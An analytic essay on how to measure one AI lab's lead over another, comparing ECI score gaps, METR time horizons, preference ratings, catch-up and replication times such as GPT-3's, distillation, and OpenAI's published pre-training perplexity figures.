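S_A(t) is the best score among the models lab A has released by date t, and S_B(t) is the same for lab B. If A is ahead on date t₀, you can measure its lead in three ways. You can count the days from t₀ until B reaches S_A(t₀). You can count the days back from t₀ to the last day on which A's best score was no higher than S_B(t₀). Or you can divide the difference, S_A(t₀) − S_B(t₀), by s, the number of points the frontier gains per year.

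$$L_{\text{wait}} = \min\{t : S_B(t) \ge S_A(t_0)\} - t_0$$

$$L_{\text{back}} = t_0 - \max\{t : S_A(t) \le S_B(t_0)\}$$

$$L_{\text{trend}} = \frac{S_A(t_0) - S_B(t_0)}{s}$$

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which has an ECI of 154.19 in Epoch's later study. Anthropic's best model that day was Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.89, so OpenAI was 4.3 points ahead. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

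| Method | What happened | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Anthropic passed 154.19 on 5 February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| Look back | OpenAI passed 149.89 on 7 August 2025, with GPT-5 | 126 days |
| Trend | 4.3 points at 14 points a year | 112 days |

The methods disagree because labs improve in jumps. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, but the new model scored 5.4 points higher, a gain that takes the frontier about 141 days at its usual rate. The waiting method counts that whole jump in Anthropic's favor. If Anthropic had made two small improvements instead, it might not have passed 154.19 until the spring, and OpenAI's measured lead in December would have been longer.

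The 126-day figure depends on GPT-5's score of 150.00 being 0.11 points higher than Opus 4.5's. In its comparison of the US and China, Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. In the scores it used there, the best OpenAI model before GPT-5.2 was less than half a point above Opus 4.5. Under that rule, OpenAI had no advantage until the day it released GPT-5.2, so the look-back figure for that day falls from 126 days to roughly zero. Whenever the follower's score is close to that of one of the leader's old models, the result can change by months depending on whether the follower scores just above or just below that model.

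Dividing by the trend avoids both problems, because it spreads every jump evenly over the year. You can also do it on the day of release. However, the result is in months of average progress, which may not match the time between any two real events. It also depends on where you start the trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by about 10.7 points a year. At that rate, the same 4.3 points equal a lead of 146 days instead of 112.

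The first two figures differ because they measure the lead at different levels. OpenAI reached the level of Opus 4.5, about 150 points, on 7 August, and Anthropic reached it 109 days later, on 24 November. The look-back figure also includes the 17 days from then until 11 December. OpenAI reached the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, about 154 points, 56 days before Anthropic did. The 109-day and 56-day gaps are based on public release dates and aren't corrected for the two labs' lags.

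### Two points in two days

When labs release models close together, the trend method can show one lab ahead even though another reached a given score first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that it set a record on the ECI, and Epoch's own page on the model, from the same month, gives its score as 167. Suppose a rival had released a model scoring 165 on 1 September. At 14 points a year, the two-point gap would convert to a 52-day lead for OpenAI, although the rival reached 165 two days before OpenAI passed it.

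The rival therefore reached 165 points two days before OpenAI. OpenAI reached 167 first, but its lead there couldn't be measured until the rival reached 167 too. If the rival did so on 10 September, the lead would be one week. The 52 days are only the time the frontier usually takes to gain two points.

A two-point difference is also well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a score of 159.35, with a published confidence interval from 155.79 to 167.47. That interval spans nearly 12 points, or ten months of progress at the usual rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released a week earlier, has a score of 156.18, with an interval from 153.09 to 164.09. If the September scores are about as uncertain, a difference of two points is no evidence of a meaningful lead. Both intervals extend much further above the score than below it, probably because few tests are hard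 enough to measure how good the best models are.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ, because their errors are partly shared. If one flawed benchmark raises both scores by three points, the difference stays the same. Epoch therefore compares models in pairs when it measures how far open models are behind. It draws random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the whole index for each sample, and counts how often one model scores higher than the other. A model that scores higher in 99% of the samples is almost certainly better, even if the intervals overlap. The same method is useful for checking a claimed lead of two points.

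Newer models have since replaced the September ones, and their ECI scores are even closer. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. On the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Astra was three points behind. Fable 5.2 led that index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

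Artificial Analysis has also changed its index in ways that affect how models rank. On 3 September Willison linked to its first results for GPT-6 Astra, which gave the model 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. On 7 September the company moved to version 4.3 of its index, which gave both models 53, and two days later Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie. The new version probably accounts for most of the change, though the company may also have retested Astra. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model 57. A chart of Astra's three scores would show the model getting worse and then partly recovering, although as far as outsiders can tell, only the company's testing had changed.

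A score can also date from before a model's release. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped version 5 of the index while the public had no access to it, as Zvi complained in *AI #192*. A lead based on that score is counted from the model's announcement rather than its release. Most models that labs keep to themselves have no public score.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the US. Epoch compared American and Chinese models through about the end of 2025 and found that the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. Using the look-back method, Epoch took the best Chinese model available on each day and counted the time since the best American model last scored no more than one point higher. The gap reached 14 months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. At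 the time of the study, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

Epoch's seven-month figure is the average lead of whichever American company was best on each day, so the average for OpenAI or Google alone would be the same or shorter.

Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind from January 2023 to October 2025 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months). Chinese models were about seven months behind, even though nearly all the leading ones are open-weight and the best American models are closed. Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama 3.1-405B counts as an open model but not as a Chinese one. Epoch rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

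The rest is probably due to the rules for calculating the lag. In the open-weight study, Epoch counted a follower as caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. When scores are noisy, that is easier than coming within one point. Epoch also averaged only over capability levels that both groups had reached. Leaving out the levels that open models hadn't reached yet makes the average lag too short.

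Epoch's later study found a gap of four months for January to May 2026, which Epoch calls slightly larger than the earlier gap. The increase may not be real, since four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method to average over days instead of capability levels.

Epoch's later result gives the gap as both four months and 8 ECI points. These figures seem to conflict, because at 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points are worth 6.4 to 6.9 months. Most of the difference again comes from the rule for catching up. Epoch counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the random samples described above, so an open model could count as level while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew from four months to six. Rounding and the uneven pace of releases could easily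 explain the remaining difference of about half a month to a month.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 shows how much this rule matters. Kimi's score was 151.60 on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Which older models Kimi K2.6 counts as level with | Last day the frontier was level | Kimi's lag on 23 April |
|---|---|---|
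| Only those with a lower score | 17 November 2025 | About 5 months |
| Also Gemini 3 Pro, 1.9 points higher | 10 December 2025 | About 4½ months |
| Also GPT-5.2 Pro, 2.6 points higher | 4 February 2026 | About 2½ months |

Kimi's interval runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so either of the more generous rows could be right under the 5% rule. Noisier scores make followers look closer under this rule, because a weaker model more often beats a stronger one by chance. The strict figure of six months doesn't have this bias, so it is the better one to compare with a lead calculated from the scores alone.

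When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). That range includes both of Epoch's estimates, although a company might understate how far behind it is.

### How long does a model stay on top?

Another way to get months is to count how long each model holds the highest score. GPT-4 held it for about a year. Going by Epoch's scores and release dates, the median for the models that have held it since is about seven weeks. Here are five recent ones, with the scores from Epoch's later study:

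| Model | Released | ECI | Days until a model with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 49 |

Leads have surely shrunk somewhat since 2023, when only OpenAI had a model like GPT-4. But the drop from a year to seven weeks also reflects how often labs release models. If a lab releases a slightly better model every two months, each release ends the previous model's time at the top, but the lab keeps its lead. For example, OpenAI held the top for 70 days with GPT-5.2 Pro and then GPT-5.3 Codex, but the table lists this as separate periods of 56 and 14 days.

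The margins between these models are also small. Each new leader beat the last by 0.7 to 1.7 points, much less than the uncertainty in the scores. An earlier version of the scores put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, which would have kept Google in the lead until 5 February, for 79 days instead of 23. GPT-4's year-long lead is much more certain than any of the later figures, because no plausible change to the index would have put another lab's model above it in the summer of 2023.

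### METR's time horizons

METR measures models by how long their tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. This makes converting to months simple, because the horizon has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. If horizons double every d days, a model with horizon H_A is ahead of one with horizon H_B by:

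$$L = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_A}{H_B}\right)$$

A model with twice the horizon is one doubling time ahead, and one with four times the horizon is two doubling times ahead.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Opus 4.5 was therefore 0.58 doublings ahead, or 52 days at that rate. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by varying amounts, lowering some by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, the lead would fall from 52 days to 23.

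These two models have nearly equal ECI scores, at 149.89 and 150.00. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, Opus 4.5's METR result would put it about 3 points ahead. Both results can be right, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, at which Anthropic's models have tended to be strong, while the ECI covers a wider range.

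The two scales agree fairly well on the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 130 days. This is longer than METR's 89-day doubling time but close to the estimates of about four months that the UK's AI Security Institute and others made later in 2026. Using a four-month doubling time instead of METR's raises the lead of Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 from 52 days to about 71.

METR's measure no longer works for comparing the best models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model, and its suite has few that would take a person days. By May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose two labs have models with true horizons of 20 and 80 hours. METR could report only that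 both exceed 16 hours, even though the second lab is two doublings ahead, or about half a year at the 89-day doubling time.

Ordinary benchmarks fail in the same way. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model that gains two ECI points improves by about ten percentage points if it started near 50%. If it started at 98%, it improves by less than one percentage point, or less than one question on a 100-question test.

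### Other reasons to distrust a score

Labs can train a model for the benchmarks people are likely to use, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public. The gap between open and closed models may therefore be larger than the public scores suggest. If this training had raised an open model's score by two points, its real lag would be about 52 days longer than the trend method gives.

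Private tests are the obvious remedy, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and whoever runs the test has to be willing to test every lab's models. The ECI combines several kinds of results, including some from the developers themselves, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they suit the developer.

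The software around a model can affect its benchmark score more than which lab built it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which carries forward the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a version that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% result cost $19,000, and the 62.7% result cost $26,000.

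The first result is safer for comparing labs, provided the other lab's model ran with the same software. The second is better for finding out what OpenAI could do in September 2026. It would be a mistake to compare one lab's best setup with another's standard one and treat the difference as a lead.

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to think before answering. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its maximum effort setting and 43 on its low one. The median for comparable models is 44, so the model ranks near the top of the field or just below the middle depending on the setting. Epoch used to score each setting separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 137.97 without extended thinking and 142.39 with it. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 115 days of progress. In the same set of scores, GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower on high effort than on medium, which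 is more likely noise than a real effect. Epoch has since combined the settings into one score per model.

Models cost more to run when they think longer, so two models with the same score can differ in cost, and one lab can lead at a given price. In the September tie, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra's cost per task at about 40% of Claude Fable 5.1's, so a customer could run about two and a half times as many tasks on Astra for the same money. To measure a lead at a fixed cost, you would compare the dates when each lab first offered a given score for, say, a dollar a task. Those dates could be quite different from the dates when each lab first reached that score at any cost.

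An overall score also hides differences between subjects. Epoch publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software and cyber security, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. That five-point difference corresponds to 130 days.

Some rankings use people's preferences instead of right answers. A website shows a user two anonymous replies to the same request, the user picks the better one, and the site turns many such choices into ratings, as in chess. With the usual formula, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference in their ratings, R:

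$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In Elo-style ratings based on people's preferences between replies, a model 35 points ahead wins about 55% of the time. These ratings don't saturate, because a better reply is always possible and users can ask about things that no benchmark covers. But people also reward tone, length and layout, and they may not notice a confident mistake. A lab could gain 35 points by making its model more pleasant, and anyone who divided that gain by the yearly trend would report it as months of progress. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

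Individual users' opinions suggest the same gap between scores and usefulness. In *AI #197*, Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step backwards for many practical uses. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things, even though Anthropic had a newer model by then. He is only one user, but customers choose models in much the same way.

He also reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, meaning the models before post-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A lab could measure it as soon as pre-training ends, which would help with dating, and it doesn't depend on a set of questions that models may eventually all answer correctly. But two labs would have to test on the same text, which neither had trained on, and correct for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Perplexity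 also wouldn't capture any of the improvements from post-training.

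## Could rivals have done it sooner, and how fast do they catch up?

A rival may have no model as good as the leader's because it lacks the chips or staff to build one, doesn't know that the approach works, or chose to build something else. The dates look the same in all three cases, but the lead is likely to last longer in some than in others. A lab without enough chips may stay behind for years. A lab that lacks only the idea can start work the day it reads the leader's paper, and a lab that chose another project can switch.

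### Why nobody else had GPT-3

Google and DeepMind could have built GPT-3 before OpenAI published it. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier concluded that both already had the engineers, the data and the computing power. Meena, a chatbot Google published in January 2020, took about a third as much training compute as GPT-3. Cottier thinks the two labs lacked conviction because they didn't realise how useful a very large language model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size.

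EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3. It knew from OpenAI's paper that the approach worked, but it couldn't get enough chips, even though a cloud company lent it some for free. Its best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and performed much worse. One of its main developers estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected this was optimistic, because the team never got to attempt the full run.

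It's harder to tell whether Google doubted the approach or just preferred other projects. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models there, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did it, but that she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. Cottier puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million. The two explanations overlap, because a manager who doubts that such a run will pay off will rank it below other work.

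DeepMind had at least started scaling up language models before GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues began this work soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind would probably have built a model like GPT-3 without OpenAI's example, but it would have taken longer.

### How much did GPT-3 hurry its rivals?

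Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He relied mostly on the trend in training compute, and averaged three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | When a model like GPT-3 was due | Months after GPT-3's paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trend for the average notable model | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| Compute trend for models that use ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
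| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 pushed other labs about a year early | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9 \text{ months}$$

Cottier gave the second estimate the most weight because nobody expected the largest model of the day to be average, and models ten times above the trend, such as Meena, were common. On that basis, GPT-3 was barely early. If he had swapped the first two weights, his combined estimate would have been 15.5 months.

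The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Two of the three estimates behind it, 2 and 25 months, lie outside it. Cottier himself says it should be wider, because the estimates share some of their data. The third estimate comes from an offhand comment about how GPT-3 affected other labs, rather than about when people expected GPT-3.

Cottier's estimate of that effect rests even more on judgment. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He based this on how surprising GPT-3's size was, how much attention it got, and what three language-model researchers told him, not on a calculation. He couldn't say whether the rivals had reacted to the paper, the excitement on Twitter or inside information.

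Cottier uses the same six-month figure for how long other labs would have taken to discover GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI had published nothing. This must mean six months longer than they actually took, since DeepMind needed seven months even with access to the paper.

### The counterfactual lead

The *counterfactual lead* is how long rivals would have needed to match a result if they had never learned of it. If DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3, and would have taken six months longer without the news, OpenAI's counterfactual lead over DeepMind was 20 months. Cottier's interval for the extra six months runs from 1 to 18 months, which gives a lead of 15 to 32 months even if the 14 months are exactly right.

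A simple model shows why nobody can read the counterfactual lead off the calendar. Suppose the leader publishes p months after finishing its model. A rival can match the result k months after hearing of it, or c months after the leader finished if it never hears. The lead that outsiders could measure, given perfect dates, is then:

$$L = \min(p + k,\; c)$$

With k = 7 and c = 20, as for GPT-3 on Cottier's guesses, the lead depends on when the leader publishes:

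| When the leader publishes | Measured lead | Counterfactual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7 months | 20 months |
| After 7 months, as OpenAI did | 14 months | 20 months |
| After 12 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| Never | 20 months | 20 months |

The leader has the same advantage in ability in every row, but it loses its lead sooner when it publishes sooner. If the rival learned from the leader, the dates show only that c is at least as large as the measured lead.

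Even k is uncertain, because it depends on what the rival had to learn. OpenAI had published a paper in January 2020 on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with size, data and compute. If that paper convinced DeepMind, the company took 11 months to act instead of 7.

The timing of rival models is the best evidence that the news of GPT-3 mattered. No lab announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did in May 2021, about a year after GPT-3's paper, and then several others followed. Cottier reasons that a year is more than enough time to build one, so most of these projects probably began after GPT-3 became public. Another lab might have had a similar model and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator, but he puts the chance below 50% because no relevant paper appeared within six months. The lack of a paper is weak evidence, though,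 since DeepMind waited twelve months to disclose Gopher.

DALL-E 2's measured lead over Imagen was probably close to its counterfactual lead. Google was almost certainly well into the Imagen project when OpenAI published DALL-E 2, so it would probably have finished at about the same time without seeing OpenAI's results.

### How long catching up takes

Published catch-up times range from a few weeks to two years, partly because people mean different things by catching up.

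| Original | Follower | Time after the announcement | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B | About two years | Same basic design, about 2% worse on average on 14 shared tests |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures | RoseTTAFold, from an academic team | Seven months | 80.3% against 90.2% on a measure of accuracy |
| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek-R1 and others | Months | A working reasoning model, close to o1 on some tests |

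Cottier counts a model as a replication if a lab trains it from scratch on the same architecture and its benchmark results differ from the original's by no more than 2%. Meta's OPT-175B only just qualifies as a replication of GPT-3. He admits the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that he chose it partly because Meta had called the two models comparable. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B was very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall, in which case Meta hadn't caught up after two years.

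Those two years are also weak evidence of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Meta needed 78 days from the start of its project to a trained model, so it wasn't trying for most of the two years. Waiting also saved Meta money. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, mainly because newer chips did more computation per dollar. Labs able to copy GPT-3 mostly preferred to beat it. Cottier found nine comparable models before OPT-175B, and measuring catch-up by the first faithful copy leaves them out because none was an attempt at a copy.

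The AlphaFold case is a better test of how far a team can get on limited information. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), notes that the academics knew the outline of DeepMind's design but none of the details of its architecture or training. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold was about ten points less accurate than DeepMind's system, so it would fail Cottier's test by a wide margin.

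How fast Anthropic caught up with OpenAI's o1 depends on whether catching up means getting the method working or releasing a product. Epoch's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after the announcement. Both figures understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had o1 before announcing it.

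Even with perfect information, a rival can't catch up at once. Epoch assumes that a new training run takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. The rival also has to run experiments to find out what works.

### What rivals learn, and how

Published methods helped small groups more than large labs. EleutherAI copied its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month. He estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only two weeks. The top labs could write their own code and collect their own data, so he thinks the useful part of the GPT-3 paper for them was the evidence that the approach worked.

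Epoch compares the effect of knowing that a result is possible to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it could be done. A lab that publishes impressive scores but hides its methods therefore still helps its rivals, because it shows them where to direct their computing power.

Staff who change labs can take know-how that never appears in a paper. Several of GPT-3's authors left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which therefore had little to learn from the published version. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft built its own AI division partly by hiring much of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in 2024. But people also move to the leading labs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, so staff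 moves may protect a lead as much as they shorten it.

A lab can also train its model on text written by a rival's model. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on the other model's probabilities for every possible output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At a guess of 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass some of R1's reasoning skill on to smaller models.

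How much survives depends on the size of the student:

| Model | Parameters in use | Score on AIME, a mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can produce broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. It finds much larger savings on single benchmarks, but a student model that does well on one test may have far less knowledge overall. The student's lab still has to run its own trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

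Distillation matters for measuring a lead because it requires access to the leader's model. A follower could be two months behind on the calendar and still have a very large counterfactual gap, because without the leader it would have had nothing to copy. If the leader stopped selling its best model, the follower would fall further behind even if its own research were as good as before.

A lab that avoids distillation should take longer to catch up, but its progress is better evidence of its own ability. Microsoft AI (2026) says it developed its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. It concedes that imitation is faster, but argues that a model trained by imitation is harder to steer. Microsoft has a commercial reason to present its slower route as better.

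### Chips, papers and efficiency

Some analysts compare what labs put into their models, which avoids the problem of dating them. Training compute is the most useful of these inputs, and Epoch considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the best Chinese models were only about seven months behind the best American ones on average. A lab's lead doesn't grow in proportion to its compute, partly because followers can use results that the leader needed that compute to produce.

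Outsiders also tend to miss most of the compute behind a model, because most public estimates cover only the final training run and labs spend more than that on experiments. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, about a quarter of the $49 million spent on the whole project, including trial and error.

Labs differ too much in efficiency for you to rank them by compute alone. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, although it calls the o1 figure speculative. It also thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently for Grok 3 and Grok 4. You can't confidently rank labs by efficiency either, because they mostly keep the necessary compute figures secret.

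Prices are public, but they are an imperfect measure of a lab's efficiency because they include a profit margin. A low price might reflect an efficient lab or one that is willing to lose money. In November 2026, OpenAI published charts comparing its GPT-6.2 models with Anthropic's best models. In most of them, Anthropic's models reached similar top scores at a much higher price, but Zvi warned in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI had chosen the charts to look good.

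The size of a company's cluster is easier to find out than its training compute, but less informative. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, the text model it announced in August 2025, on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Albergotti, xAI used more than 100,000 for Grok. 15,000 chips running for 70 days do as much work as 105,000 of the same chips running for ten. The smaller cluster also didn't mean that Microsoft lacked resources. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the company was already developing the next versions in some of the largest data centres in the world. Labs also use their chips to serve customers, and OpenAI argued in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that infrastructure isn't valuable just because it is large.

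Research output was a reasonable measure of a lab's lead when labs published most of what they did. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by publications, citations, size of training runs and contributions to new algorithms. Google, OpenAI and Meta stood out for carrying out some of the largest training runs and developing many of the innovations behind large language models.

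That comparison is now out of date, and publication counts were already becoming a less reliable measure when it was made. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 17,000 papers and found that industry's share had fallen in 2023, largely because Google and other big companies published less. These companies were still doing research, so counting papers understated their strength.

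### OpenAI's pre-training figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well the company's base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Labs usually keep such measurements secret. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the release to 22 November 2026. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on common limits based partly on this measure, and acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

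The figures are log-perplexities. For a text of N tokens, you take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Researchers also call this the pre-training loss. Predicting every token perfectly would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

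Microsoft soon added a result for one of its models, MAI-2 Base, which Suleyman announced in a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column below converts each figure into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
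|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

OpenAI's and Microsoft's figures can be compared directly because Microsoft tested its model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission, and the model uses the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suleyman put the result in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft was therefore at least 0.059 behind OpenAI's best, about three quarters of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

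That gap doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Zvi observed that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply in 2026, so the same difference in loss could represent years of OpenAI's work at one point on the curve and months at another. Some of the curve's shape may also be an error. Zvi notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the company corrected for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test text is small.

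The choice of text may favour OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that its models did not see in training. Those models may still have trained on similar code by the same programmers, which Microsoft's models presumably did not. Pachocki reported results on code because OpenAI relies on those results most. He noted that code is a poor test of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

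Other labs would have to deal with different tokenizers as well. Suppose Lab A's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80. Lab B's splits the same text into 200 longer tokens, with a loss of 0.95. Lab A looks better, but its total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200, and Lab B's is only 200 × 0.95 = 190. Lab B's model predicts the text better. Suleyman suggested solving this by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

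$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N\ell}{B \ln 2}$$

Here B is the number of bytes. Lab A gets 0.289 and Lab B 0.274. The labs would also need a text that none of them had written.

As Pachocki acknowledges, the measure also misses gains from post-training and reasoning, which turned OpenAI base models that were hardly better than GPT-4's into far stronger products. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Two labs could have equal losses and be many months apart in what their finished models can do.

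OpenAI's main rivals had not published comparable figures. Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own, and thought the figures didn't need to be comparable across labs at first, since each lab's trend would still be informative. He also thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, when the legal quiet period after its stock market listing was due to end.

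## How far ahead of public models are the labs' internal models in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra reached their first outside users roughly one to two months after Anthropic and OpenAI had an early version. For most other leading models of 2026, outsiders don't know even roughly when the lab had an early version. The labs also have models they have never released, and nobody outside can say how far ahead those are. OpenAI shelved one of them shortly before its planned launch, and both companies have announced mathematical results from models the public can't use.

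### How long recent models took to come out

Each row starts from the earliest date at which outsiders can place some version of the model inside its lab.

| Model | Earliest internal date | What that date marks | Limited access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | The Q* project existed | None known | September 2024, about 10 months later |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Staff began using an early version | 7 April 2026, 42 days later | None by October 2026 |
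| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Unknown | | None known | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | About July 2026 | End of pre-training, on an outsider's estimate | 3 September 2026, five to nine weeks later | Planned for the days after 3 September |
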